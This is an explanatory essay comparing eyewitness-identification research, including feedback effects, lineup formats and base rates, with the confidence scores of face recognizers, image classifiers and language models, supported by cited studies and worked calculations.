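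The experimenters asked the witnesses how sure they had been before the feedback, and the feedback could not have changed that. Learning that the police suspect somebody should make a witness surer that the person is guilty, since the police usually have grounds, but it does not justify the witness in claiming to have been surer earlier.

Even if a witness reasonably becomes more confident after learning whom the police suspect, that confidence would mislead a court, because the court would count the same evidence twice. Suppose the witness's memory makes guilt twice as likely as innocence, starting from even odds, and the other police evidence is five times as probable if the suspect is guilty. A court that uses each piece once arrives at odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance of guilt. If the police reveal their suspicions and the witness's confidence then reflects the 10 to 1 odds, a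 court that adds the police evidence again reaches 50 to 1, or 98 percent.

*The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined experiments with about 7,000 participants from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. The table gives its results as reported in the National Academies' slides, *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*. Each number is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average answers with and without confirming feedback.

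| What the witness had to judge | Effect of confirming feedback |
|---|---|
| How certain they had been | 0.98 |
| How willing they would be to testify | 0.98 |
| How good a basis they had for the identification | 0.90 |
| How easy the identification had been | 0.86 |
| How good their view had been | 0.58 |
| How closely they had paid attention | 0.48 |

A shift of one standard deviation matters most at the top of the confidence scale. Only 6 percent of mistaken witnesses who received no feedback reported confidence of 80 percent or more, compared with 29 percent of those who received it. This is almost exactly the increase a bell curve predicts when its average rises by one standard deviation.

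Feedback also raises the confidence of accurate witnesses, but by less. High confidence would remain as good a sign of accuracy only if the share of accurate witnesses who report it also rose nearly fivefold, which is impossible if more than 21 percent of them were highly confident to begin with. If there were equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses, and the share of accurate witnesses who were highly confident rose from 40 to 50 percent, the accuracy of highly confident witnesses would fall from 87 to 63 percent.

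Confirming feedback also makes it harder for people judging testimony to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) describes an earlier experiment by Smalarz and Wells in which volunteers watched videos of witnesses testifying. The volunteers believed 70 percent of the accurate witnesses and 36 percent of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63 percent of both groups when the witnesses had received confirming feedback.

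In two decisions from the 1970s, the US Supreme Court told judges to consider a witness's certainty, view and attention when deciding whether an identification is reliable. Feedback inflates what witnesses report about all three, so a suggestive remark by a detective can make an identification look better on the test judges use to decide whether suggestion has made it unreliable.

The effect is large enough that psychologists now use it as a research tool. In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, researchers gave witnesses feedback to test whether a new statistical model of lineup decisions would detect the resulting change in their confidence.

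### Why witnesses can't recover their first answer

If nobody recorded a witness's confidence at the lineup, a court may ask the witness to recall it. The feedback experiments asked people to do the same, and their answers were wrong. Witnesses also can't correct for the feedback's influence, because they don't notice it. In the 1998 experiments, most witnesses denied that the feedback had affected their answer, but it had affected them as much as it affected those who admitted its influence.

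Wells, Olson and Charman, in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, explain this by suggesting that people form hardly any memory of how confident they were. When asked later, they work out an answer from what they know by then. Since they apparently picked the right man, they conclude that they must have had a good view and been fairly sure. In the experiment that best supports this explanation, witnesses spent three minutes privately thinking about their confidence, view and attention before they received feedback. This largely removed the effect of the feedback, presumably because they could then remember their earlier judgments.

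Wells and colleagues found that confirming feedback distorted witnesses' memories about as much when it came after 48 hours as when it came at once. Their witnesses were 253 students who had watched a one-minute video of a man planting a bomb on a roof and had then picked an innocent person. Disconfirming feedback had no reliable effect, unlike in 1998. So it isn't enough for the police to keep quiet during the lineup. Wells and colleagues mention that FBI agents at the time could not comment on a witness's choice but also did not ask how confident the witness was, so a later remark could have shaped the only confidence statement anyone took.

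Administrators may also influence a witness without saying anything about the choice. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) randomly assigned volunteers to be witnesses or lineup administrators. They led some administrators to believe the culprit was in a particular position, although he was not in the lineup, and gave all the administrators a script to follow exactly. Wixted and Wells report that witnesses who picked the expected person were much more confident than those whose administrator expected nobody. Videotapes showed that the administrators' gestures and tone after the choice depended on what they believed. All of the administrators said they had given no feedback, and 95 percent of the witnesses said they had received none.

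Training administrators to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough, since these administrators thought they had been careful. Blind administration, where the person running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, avoids the problem. If a small department has no such person, the officer in charge can shuffle the photographs in folders or use a laptop with the screen turned away, so that the officer can't see which photograph the witness is looking at.

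After choosing, witnesses should state their confidence in their own words before anyone says anything else, and a camera should record the whole procedure. Thompson first said "I think", and the detectives' follow-up questions were enough to make her more certain. Blind administration alone would protect only the first statement, because witnesses can later infer from an arrest or an indictment that they chose the suspect. Confidence also rises when a witness prepares for cross-examination or hears that another witness picked the same person.

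A good record of a witness's first statement may not be enough if jurors also hear the later, inflated testimony. Smalarz videotaped some witnesses' statements before they received feedback, then showed the tapes to some of the evaluators who judged their later testimony. The tapes did not improve the evaluators' judgments. This was a weak test because feedback in this experiment had not made accurate and mistaken witnesses harder to tell apart, so the tapes had little to correct. Still, the result gives courts some reason to follow strictly Wixted and Wells's recommendation that jurors rely only on the first statement when they assess an identification.

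### Test faces that the recognizer has already seen

Once developers stop training a recognizer, it gives the same score to the same two images every time. Praise from a detective can't raise the score, and another laboratory can reproduce it years later if it has the same images and software version. In this respect a recognizer is better than any witness, although the people who review its matches can still be influenced.

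Operators learn from tests how far to trust a recognizer's confidence score, and a test that is too easy will lead them to trust it too much. A test can be too easy because the people in it also appeared in the training data. The recognizer has learned to tell those particular people apart, so it will be more accurate on their photographs than on photographs of people it wasn't trained on.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured the size of this error. They used a separate recognizer, trained on other data, to check whether people in test collections also appeared in WebFace42M, a training collection of about 2 million people. Because the best match among 2 million strangers can score high by chance, they first searched for 4,000 people whose own entries they had hidden. They then flagged a test person only if that person's best match scored higher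 than 99.9 percent of these chance matches.

The search flagged 14 percent of the people in IJB-C, a widely used test set, even though WebFace42M's developers said they had removed its overlap with IJB-C. One person checked 100 of the flagged matches by eye. Many of the training images were too poor to judge, but about 69 percent of the remaining matches were correct, which suggests that roughly one in ten IJB-C subjects was still in the training data. In a third collection, MS1MV3, the search flagged 89 percent of the people.

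To measure how much this matters, Dai and colleagues took a recognizer trained only on WebFace42M and tested it on MS1MV3. They set the threshold to produce a chosen false match rate and counted the true matches that scored below the threshold. They then removed the flagged people and some duplicate entries from the test, and repeated the measurement with the same recognizer on the roughly 10,000 people who remained.

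| Chosen false match rate | True matches missed, everyone in the test | True matches missed, flagged people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

Size alone did not make the smaller test harder. When Dai and colleagues instead kept 20 random groups of the same size, the miss rate at the strictest setting stayed between 1.24 and 1.87 percent.

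The effect comes mostly from the rare pairs of strangers that the recognizer scores as very similar. Ordinary pairs of different people received almost identical scores whether or not the recognizer had trained on them. But the score that only one pair in a million exceeded was 0.31 for people in the training data and 0.53 for everyone else. Training had lowered the scores of the most confusable pairs, but only for people in the training data. With everyone in the test, a threshold of 0.34 therefore seemed strict enough for a false match rate of one in a million, but removing the flagged people raised the required threshold to 0.53.

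The table expresses the error as missed matches, but the low threshold is more dangerous for an overseer. Among the people who remained, one pair of strangers in 10,000 scored above 0.20 and one in a million scored above 0.53. An operator who relied on the contaminated test and set the threshold at 0.34 would expect one false match per million comparisons. With unfamiliar faces, the true rate would be higher, between one in a million and one in 10,000.

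The exact size of the effect is less certain. The factor of 13.9 could plausibly be from 11.5 to 17.2, and two other recognizers gave factors of 11.3 and 6.6. All three had trained on WebFace42M or a related collection. MS1MV3 is also an extreme case, because nearly nine in ten of its people were in the training data. A test set with an overlap of one in ten should overstate a recognizer's accuracy less. It is more certain that the error grows as the threshold becomes stricter, so an operator can't correct it by adding a fixed margin.

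Overlap also distorts comparisons between products. On the full test at the strictest setting, a publicly available recognizer missed 3.2 times as many true matches as the best one. Removing the overlap reduced that ratio to 1.5.

Removing the overlap does not guarantee a realistic test. IJB-C contains 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but they involve only 3,531 individuals, so the comparisons often repeat much the same information. Dai and colleagues estimate that, at a false match rate of one in a million, they provide as much information as about 2.7 million independent comparisons. A developer who claims that rate on IJB-C therefore relies on the equivalent of fewer than three independent false matches, which is far weaker evidence than the 17 filler choices in the Houston police study.

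The choice of photographs can matter more than overlap. Dai and colleagues built a new test from photographs of 150,000 people who were not in one recognizer's training data. At a false match rate of one in a million, the recognizer missed 18.5 percent of true matches when the test used four random photographs of each person, but only 0.85 percent when it used the first four in each person's file, which tend to resemble one another.

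Train-test overlap and police feedback both lead an overseer to see more certainty than the evidence supports. Feedback changes what a witness reports about one identification, and nobody can recover the original answer. Overlap doesn't change the scores but misleads people about what they mean, so a new test on faces absent from the training data can correct the misunderstanding.

### Models that state their own confidence

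Conversational AI models can also identify what a picture shows and say in words how sure they are. Developers first train such a model to predict text and then adjust it with rewards for good answers, a stage called *post-training*. These rewards can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, however small, then scores more on average than "I don't know". The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward unless the people rating the answers prefer ones that sound sure.

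Developers can change this by subtracting k points for each wrong answer. Guessing then earns

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 9 points, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the model's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from under 1 percentage point before post-training to about 7 points afterwards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. When they also rewarded the model for stating a confidence close to its actual chance of being right, calibration improved without any loss of accuracy. Post-training can therefore distort a model's confidence, but whether it does depends on what developers reward.

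Post-training somewhat resembles the detectives asking Thompson whether she was sure, because approval for sounding certain could raise confidence in both cases. But post-training changes how a model answers everyone afterward. An overseer can measure the resulting overconfidence on questions with known answers and correct for it, which nobody could have done for Thompson's single identification.

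The parallel with witnesses is closer within a conversation, where a model's earlier answers and the user's reactions become part of the text it works from. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) asked language models a question, gave them advice, and then asked again, sometimes showing them their first answer and sometimes hiding it. Seeing the answer made the models more confident in it and less willing to change it, although it gave them no new evidence. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so a user's objection could lower their confidence more than it should. The experiments used text questions and models that developers have since replaced, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models that identify faces or objects.

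Witnesses and these models both appear to base their confidence partly on a previous choice or someone's reaction to it, though the underlying processes may differ. Wells and colleagues think witnesses are vulnerable because they barely remember how sure they were, whereas a model's conversation may contain its earlier statement word for word. A useful precaution in both cases is to record the first answer and its confidence before giving any hint of the expected answer. With a model, the operator can also start a new conversation and show it the same picture without the earlier exchange, whereas the detectives could not show Thompson a lineup as though she had never seen Cotton's photograph.

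## Comparing candidates with each other or judging each alone

When Jennifer Thompson said that Ronald Cotton looked "the most like" her attacker, she was comparing the men in the lineup with each other. In a *relative judgement* like this, the witness looks for the face that best matches the memory. In an *absolute judgement*, the witness decides whether each face is the culprit's, regardless of how the others look. Relative judgements are dangerous because some face is always the best match, even when the culprit is absent. Many image classifiers have a similar weakness, because they divide their confidence among the names on a list and have no option for "none of these".

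The photo lineup in Uriah Courtney's case encouraged relative judgement. According to the National Academies guide, both witnesses had described a man with a goatee. Only two of the five fillers had facial hair, and Courtney's goatee stood out most. Both witnesses picked him, although the victim said only that his photograph was "most similar".

### One face at a time

In 1985 the psychologists Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed a way to discourage relative judgements. In the usual *simultaneous* lineup, a witness sees all the faces together, but in their *sequential* lineup, the witness sees one face at a time and says yes or no to each. The procedure ends at the first yes, so the witness cannot wait for a better match. In their experiment, witnesses who saw a sequential lineup identified the innocent suspect much less often and the culprit only slightly less often.

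Other laboratories found the same pattern, and in 2011 a meta-analysis of 72 tests by Steblay, Dysart and Wells favoured the sequential format. Police in Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30 percent of US jurisdictions adopted some version of it, according to Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*

Many of these studies compared the formats by their *diagnosticity ratio*,

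diagnosticity ratio = H / F,

where H and F are again the shares of culprits and innocent suspects that witnesses identify. The trouble is that witnesses can raise this ratio just by becoming more reluctant to pick anyone. Gronlund and Benjamin illustrate this with an invented true-or-false exam. Three groups of students know the material equally well and gain a point for each correct answer, but they lose different amounts for a mistake.

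| Penalty for an error | Hit rate (H) | False alarm rate (F) | Diagnosticity ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 48% | 2% | 24 | 2.0 |
| 5 points | 60% | 4% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1 point | 82% | 14% | 6 | 2.0 |

The students who risk 10 points answer only when they are nearly certain. Their ratio is four times that of the students who risk 1 point, but their d′ is the same, so they know no more. A sequential lineup could look better for the same reason. It would put fewer innocent suspects at risk but let more culprits escape, and witnesses would be no better at telling the two apart.

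### The case for seeing the faces together

Mickes, Flowe and Wixted compared simultaneous and sequential lineups with ROC curves in 2012. A stricter threshold only moves the result along such a curve, so it gives no advantage by itself. The researchers were surprised to find better discrimination with simultaneous lineups. According to Kaesler and colleagues, this was true in only one of the three experiments, but several later studies found the same. By 2017 the US Department of Justice had withdrawn its recommendation to use sequential lineups, and a year later Gronlund and Benjamin wrote that the general superiority of simultaneous lineups was "not in question".

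ROC curves have a problem of their own when a sequential lineup stops at the first yes. Suppose a witness would say yes to the culprit's face with probability h and to any filler with probability f. The witness reaches the culprit only after rejecting every filler that comes earlier. If the culprit is equally likely to be in any of six positions, the share of culprits identified is

(h / 6) × [1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)⁵].

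In a sequential lineup, witnesses with a d′ of 2 and a strict threshold might say yes to the culprit 50 percent of the time when the culprit appears, and to each filler 2.3 percent of the time. They would identify 47 percent of culprits. With a looser threshold, those rates might be 84 and 16 percent, and they would identify 57 percent. If they loosened it until the rates were 98 and 50 percent, they would identify only 32 percent, because they would usually pick a filler before the culprit appeared. The simulation in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* produced a curve that bends back in this way, although the simulated witnesses remembered the culprit equally well in simultaneous and sequential lineups. A smaller area under the sequential curve therefore doesn't prove that the format makes it harder to recognize the culprit.

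Kaesler and colleagues built a signal-detection model that includes the stopping rule and used it to estimate d′ directly. In their own experiment, with 589 participants, d′ was 1.83 for simultaneous lineups and 1.89 for sequential ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 36 sets of results with 10,913 participants, the simultaneous advantage averaged only 0.09. In the older studies, witnesses set a stricter threshold in sequential lineups, which supports the suspicion that this strictness had been mistaken for better discrimination. In eight studies published since 2011, the average threshold was the same for both types of lineup.

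In 2025, Wixted and Mickes found a larger advantage for simultaneous lineups in data from the Houston police lineups and from an experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells that varied viewing distance. Neither study used a stopping rule, so every witness saw every face. In Houston, the estimated d′ was 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. In the Ayala data, it was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones.

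Strictness can't explain these gaps. The published counts from the Ayala experiment imply that, in both formats, witnesses falsely identified an innocent suspect in about 7 percent of lineups without the culprit. But they identified 64 percent of culprits in simultaneous lineups and 56 percent in sequential ones. The estimated false alarm rates in Houston did not differ either. The Ayala gap is the better evidence, because the experimenters knew who was guilty. The Houston estimates come from 187 simultaneous and 161 sequential lineups, and they depend on a model's estimate of how many contained the culprit.

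The missing stopping rule may partly explain why Wixted and Mickes found an advantage and Kaesler and colleagues did not. A witness who must see all the faces before deciding has to remember the earlier ones, and those faces may interfere with the memory of the culprit. British police use such a procedure, in which witnesses watch nine short videos twice. In one experiment it led to poorer discrimination than a simultaneous lineup, but a second experiment didn't reliably confirm this. But the stopping rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nyman and colleagues used one in their 2019 study and still found a higher d′ with simultaneous lineups.

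### Why comparison might help

Wixted and Mickes proposed an explanation in 2014 called *diagnostic-feature-detection* theory. Everyone in a fair lineup fits the witness's description, so they might all have the culprit's dark hair and approximate age. Those features make every face seem familiar but can't show which one is the culprit's. A witness who sees the faces together can notice what they share, ignore it, and focus on a feature that differs, such as a crooked nose.

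The most direct support comes from an experiment by Colloff and Wixted, which Kaesler and colleagues describe. Some witnesses saw the suspect's photograph alone, and others saw it surrounded by five similar faces that they weren't allowed to choose. The second group was better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, although both groups answered the same question about one person.

An eye-tracking experiment did not find this process at work. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, tested 100 students on 12 lineups each. In nine of the lineups, the researchers edited the correct face's eyes, nose or mouth onto all six faces. If the theory works through visual attention, the students should have looked less at the shared feature, and those who did so most should have been the most accurate.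 Neither happened, and the lineup format had no significant effect on accuracy. However, every lineup contained the correct face and the students had to choose someone, so the experiment could not show whether comparison prevents false identifications. Witnesses might also discount a shared feature without looking away from it.

Defenders of the sequential format object to ROC analysis. Wells, Smalarz and Smith argued that it reduces a lineup's three possible outcomes to two, picks of the suspect and everything else. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* presents their alternative explanation for why lineups beat a single photograph, *filler siphoning*, in which fillers absorb mistaken choices that would otherwise fall on an innocent suspect, without improving the witness's judgement. This is a good warning against treating an ROC curve as a measure of memory. But filler siphoning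 doesn't easily explain a difference between two formats with the same number of fillers, or the Colloff and Wixted result, where nobody could pick the surrounding faces.

A court might also reasonably prefer the original sequential lineup because it is stricter, and convicting an innocent person is worse than missing a guilty one. But police could get the same protection from a simultaneous lineup by acting only on more confident identifications. The sequential version without a stopping rule did not reduce false identifications in Houston or in the Ayala experiment.

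### Format and the most confident witnesses

Better discrimination doesn't by itself make certainty more trustworthy, so the most confident witnesses have to be compared separately. The table gives results for witnesses in the Ayala experiment who were at least 90 percent confident. These results come from the counts that Wixted and Mickes published, weighted as if half the lineups in each format had contained the culprit.

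| Witnesses at least 90 percent confident | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Share of culprits they identified | 30% | 24% |
| Chosen suspects who were guilty | 98% | 96% |
| All choices that were correct, counting fillers as errors | 86% | 73% |

For a court, the two formats are close, since a confident identification of the suspect was very likely to be right in both. The two-point difference is based on only about 9 estimated identifications of an innocent suspect in one format and 14 in the other. The last row includes far more errors, and its gap is too large to be mostly chance. Confident witnesses made about twice as many wrong picks per correct pick when they saw the faces one at a time, but most of the people they wrongly picked were fillers.

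Kaesler and colleagues used the stopping rule and found no such gap. When participants were more than 90 percent confident, 24 of their 28 choices were correct in simultaneous lineups and 32 of 35 in sequential ones. There were too few errors to tell whether either format is slightly better. Showing faces one at a time has not made confident witnesses reliably more accurate, and without a stopping rule it may make them less accurate.

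### Implausible alternatives

Comparison can also make a witness too confident. In *The Dud Effect*, Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) tested the effect of adding *duds*, people who hardly resemble the culprit, to a lineup. They showed 110 students a video of a man planting a bomb on a roof, then a lineup that did not contain him. Some students saw two men who moderately resembled him. Others saw the same two men and four duds. All the students had to pick someone.

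Only two students picked a dud, a lineup member who looked little like the culprit. Among the rest, average confidence in the mistaken choice was 6.6 out of 10 without the duds and 7.9 with them, even though the duds provided no evidence about the two plausible men. Three further experiments also found higher confidence in mistaken identifications when duds were present. Two of those experiments suggested that duds make the other faces seem more like the culprit by contrast.

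The usual test of a fair lineup would miss this effect because mock witnesses rarely choose a dud, so a lineup with two plausible faces has about the same functional size with or without four duds. Charman and colleagues point out that police who add poor fillers to strengthen a lineup may instead make a mistaken witness more certain. Replacing good fillers with poor ones is worse, since earlier experiments found that more witnesses then choose an innocent suspect, and with more confidence.

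### A share of the confidence

Because softmax percentages must sum to 100, the figure for one name depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose a photograph produces a score of 5 for Anna and 4 for each of five other people. Anna's share is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5e⁴) = 35 percent.

If the other five scores are 0, Anna's share is 97 percent, although her own score is still 5. If all six scores then fall by 4, Anna has 1 and the others have −4. Her share is still 97 percent, because every term in the formula shrinks by the same factor, e⁻⁴, which cancels. The percentage therefore doesn't show that the face may have become a much poorer match for everybody on the list.

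This resembles a lineup in which poor fillers have replaced good ones, because weaker alternatives make the leading candidate look more certain. It differs from the dud effect, in which experimenters added people without replacing anyone. If Anna scores 5 and her one rival scores 4, softmax gives Anna 73 percent. Adding four people who score 0 lowers this to 72 percent, whereas adding poor matches to a lineup made human witnesses more confident.

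One alternative is a *one-versus-all* classifier, which asks a separate yes-or-no question about each person. It converts each raw score z into a probability with

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the answers don't have to sum to 100 percent. Another is to add a "none of these" output to the softmax list. The table shows how each would treat the same scores if "none of these" always had a score of 3.

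| Anna's score | Each of the other five | Softmax: Anna | One-versus-all: Anna | Softmax with "none of these": Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 35% | 99% | 34% |
| 5 | 0 | 97% | 99% | 86% |
| 1 | −4 | 97% | 73% | 12% |
| −3 | −8 | 97% | 5% | under 1% |

Both alternatives respond when all the scores fall, but judging each candidate alone has a drawback, visible in the first row. The one-versus-all classifier gives a 99 percent probability that the photograph shows Anna and a 98 percent probability for each of the other five, though it can show at most one of them. An overseer who sees only Anna's figure would not know that five other people fit almost as well, whereas softmax makes the ambiguity obvious.

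Engineers also can't get a trustworthy one-versus-all classifier just by applying a new formula to a network trained with softmax. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax percentages nor the loss, so softmax training doesn't set the overall level of the scores. Engineers have to train the yes-or-no outputs directly so that a score of 0 means an even chance.

### Testing classifiers on strangers

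*Open-set recognition* is the task of naming the people or objects a system knows while rejecting everything else as unknown. Researchers test it by leaving some classes out of training and then including them in the test, much as eyewitness researchers use target-absent lineups.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) replaced softmax with a method called OpenMax, which records how the network typically represents each known class. When a new picture's representation is unusually far from the typical one for a class, OpenMax moves part of that class's score to an "unknown" output. On a large collection of photographs that included unfamiliar classes, OpenMax rejected unknowns better than a rule that rejected any picture whose top softmax percentage was low.

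A "none of these" output must be trained on negative examples, meaning objects outside the known classes, and nobody can supply examples of every kind. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), Dhamija, Günther and Boult found that such an output and a threshold on softmax both helped, but neither was generally sufficient for kinds of object absent from all the training data. They got better results by training the network to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes when given a negative example.

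In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020), Padhy and colleagues tested one-versus-all training, which gives each class its own yes-or-no output. They reported that softmax gave misleadingly high confidence on unfamiliar pictures, and that one-versus-all training could improve calibration with about the same accuracy on known classes.

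These methods have less of an advantage over a well-trained ordinary classifier. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2022), Vaze, Han and colleagues found that classifiers that were better at telling known classes apart were generally also better at rejecting unknown ones. With better training, a plain softmax network rivalled the specialized methods, especially when the researchers detected unknowns by its largest raw score instead of its softmax percentage. Rejection was harder when the unknown classes closely resembled the known ones. A separate yes-or-no output won't necessarily help with this, because a stranger who looks very like Anna can still score high on "Is this Anna?"

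### Choosing a candidate and accepting one

The lineup findings don't support judging candidates one at a time as a general rule, because witnesses who see the faces together discriminate at least as well as those who see them singly, and possibly better. The softmax example shows a different problem. A percentage calculated only from the differences between candidates can't show that all of them are poor matches.

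Witnesses may make a very similar calculation. In one model of lineup decisions, the *ensemble model*, the witness subtracts the average match of the other faces from the match of the best one. That difference is 1, 5 and 5 for the first three rows of the table above, so it also stays the same when all six scores fall by 4. The model fits the data from Kaesler and colleagues' simultaneous lineups very well, although a model based on the best face alone also fits them adequately.

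If witnesses do decide this way, good fillers make it safe. When the culprit is absent from a fair lineup, several faces match the description about equally well and none is far ahead. But nobody chooses the people on a classifier's list to resemble a stranger who turns up in a photograph. The stranger may look a little like Anna and nothing like the other five, so Anna stands out, as Courtney did with his conspicuous goatee. Comparison can then identify Anna as the best candidate, but a separate test has to decide whether the match is good enough to accept.

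Face search already keeps these steps apart. The software scores each face in the database against the probe without reference to the other faces, and an operator can require a minimum score. If police search without a threshold, a person looking at a list of similar faces decides whether to accept or reject them. As with a lineup, the question is then whether that person compares the faces with each other or judges each alone. Italian police use a system that always lists 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images.

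In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) reproduced that system with 180 untrained people. Each person studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it among 50 others, and could open the original beside any candidate. When the right face was missing, people made fewer false matches if they saw a large group of faces together than if they saw four or one at a time. This result is the opposite of what Lindsay and Wells's original argument implied.

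An investigator who works through a candidate list one face at a time should count the errors across the whole list, because each comparison is another chance to make a false match. In one pair of earlier photo-matching tests that Naser and colleagues cite, people made false matches in 37 percent of ten-face arrays that lacked the right person, but in only 15 percent of comparisons with a single wrong face. These results seem to favour single comparisons, but each array gave people ten chances to be wrong. If someone compared ten wrong faces separately and had a 15 percent chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false match would be about 80 percent.

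## Large databases, base rates and look-alikes

A reviewer who checks ten wrong faces has ten chances to make a mistake, and a police face search compares the probe photograph with millions of faces. Whether a match is likely to be right depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how often the person sought is in the lineup or database. A larger database is also more likely to contain close look-alikes. The search finds the innocent people who look most like the culprit, so a witness who views a lineup afterwards may well make the same mistake as the software.

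### How often the suspect is guilty

In most eyewitness experiments, half the lineups contain the culprit. Real lineups may contain him more or less often, and the same identification then means something different. Wixted and Wells show this with curves that start from the probability of guilt before the lineup and give the probability after a witness identifies the suspect. If b is the base rate, and H and F are the shares of guilty and innocent suspects whom witnesses at some level of confidence identify, then

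P(guilty, given an identification) = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

H and F come from fair six-person lineups in an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues. Moderately confident witnesses identified 72.3 percent of guilty suspects (H) and 10.6 percent of innocent ones (F). With a base rate of 50 percent, their identifications would be right 87 percent of the time. The table extends the calculation to other base rates and levels of confidence.

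| Witness's confidence | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 35% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14% | 65% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| Moderate | 6% | 43% | 79% | 87% | 96% |
| Low | 4% | 30% | 68% | 80% | 94% |

High-confidence identifications stay above 90 percent accurate until the base rate drops below 35 percent, while low-confidence ones fall below 90 percent once it drops below 70 percent. (Wixted and Wells's main text gives low-confidence accuracy as 63 percent at a base rate of 35 percent, but their appendix gives that figure for a base rate of 30 percent, and the same data imply 68 percent at 35.) Confidence therefore matters most when the police often have the wrong person, because even a hesitant identification is usually right if nine suspects in ten are guilty.

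"High" here covers the top two points of a seven-point scale. The most confident witnesses in the 15 experiments that Wixted and Wells averaged were more accurate, at 97.1 percent with a 50 percent base rate. By the same formula, their identifications would stay above 90 percent accurate until the base rate fell to about 21 percent.

Police can influence the base rate, because they decide how much evidence to require before putting someone in a lineup. In a national survey, more than a third of US crime investigators thought they needed no evidence. Behrman and Richards examined 306 lineups from northern California in which a witness identified somebody. They found minimal earlier evidence against the suspect in 30 percent of the cases and none in another 40 percent. Wixted and Wells recommend that police have some objective evidence of guilt before conducting a lineup.

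### Estimating the base rate in Houston

Nobody knows which suspects in real lineups are guilty, but witnesses' choices let us estimate how many are. According to the counts in Wixted and Mickes, witnesses in the Houston police study chose 114 suspects and 104 fillers. Even if every filler choice came from a lineup without the culprit, dividing the 104 by five as before gives only about 21 innocent suspects among the 114. That leaves about 93 guilty suspects, so at least 27 percent of the 348 lineups contained the culprit.

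The true figure must be higher, because some witnesses will have missed a culprit who was there. But the witnesses' confidence suggests that most of them remembered the culprit well, and so that misses were fairly rare. Of the 114 suspect choices, 71 were highly confident, compared with 17 of the 104 filler choices. If the witnesses' memories had been weak, they would have identified many of the guilty suspects only hesitantly.

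Researchers can make the same inference more exactly with a signal-detection model. They try different combinations of base rate, discriminability and confidence standards, calculate how often each would produce each kind of choice, and keep the one that makes the real counts most probable. For Houston, the best-fitting combination had a base rate of 35 percent, which means that about 65 percent of the suspects were innocent. A base rate of 50 percent fitted the data significantly worse.

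Wixted and Mickes tested the method on the viewing-distance experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells, where the true base rate was known. They combined the lineups with and without the culprit, as if the data had come from the police. The model estimated a base rate of 45 percent for simultaneous lineups (the true figure was 50) and 60 percent for sequential lineups (the true figure was 61). When they mixed the data so that 35 percent of the lineups contained the culprit, the estimates were 32 and 37 percent.

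These are good results, although fair lineups make the task easier. If something other than memory had drawn Houston witnesses to innocent suspects, more than 21 of the chosen suspects could have been innocent, and the minimum of 27 percent would be too high. But the version of the model that allows for this bias also gave 35 percent. Wixted and Mickes know of no comparable estimate for any other police department, so 35 percent may not be typical.

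With a base rate of 35 percent, witnesses as accurate as the most confident ones in the 15 experiments would be right about 95 percent of the time instead of 97. Confident identifications can still be reliable at a base rate this low, but the base rate in a database search can be far lower because the search covers so many people.

### The arithmetic of a database search

Suppose a database holds N faces and the software's false match rate is f. A search then produces about N × f false matches. If the person sought is in the database in a share b of searches, and the software finds that person in a share h of those, the share of all matches that are right is

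bh / (bh + Nf).

With 10 million faces and a false match rate of one in a million, each search produces about 10 false matches. If the person is in the database half the time, and the software finds them 95 percent of the time when they are, each search also produces an average of 0.475 true matches. Only about 4.5 percent of the matches are therefore right. The table shows how much a stricter threshold helps, assuming the software still finds 95 percent of the people who are in the database.

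| False match rate | False matches per search | Matches that are right if the person is present in half of searches | Matches that are right if the person is present in 1% of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 83% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 98% | 49% |

Even with a false match rate of one in a billion, a match is no more likely to be right than wrong when the person sought is rarely in the database. To make 95 percent of matches right in the last column, the software would need a false match rate of one in 20 billion. In practice, the software would also miss more people at such a strict threshold, so h would fall.

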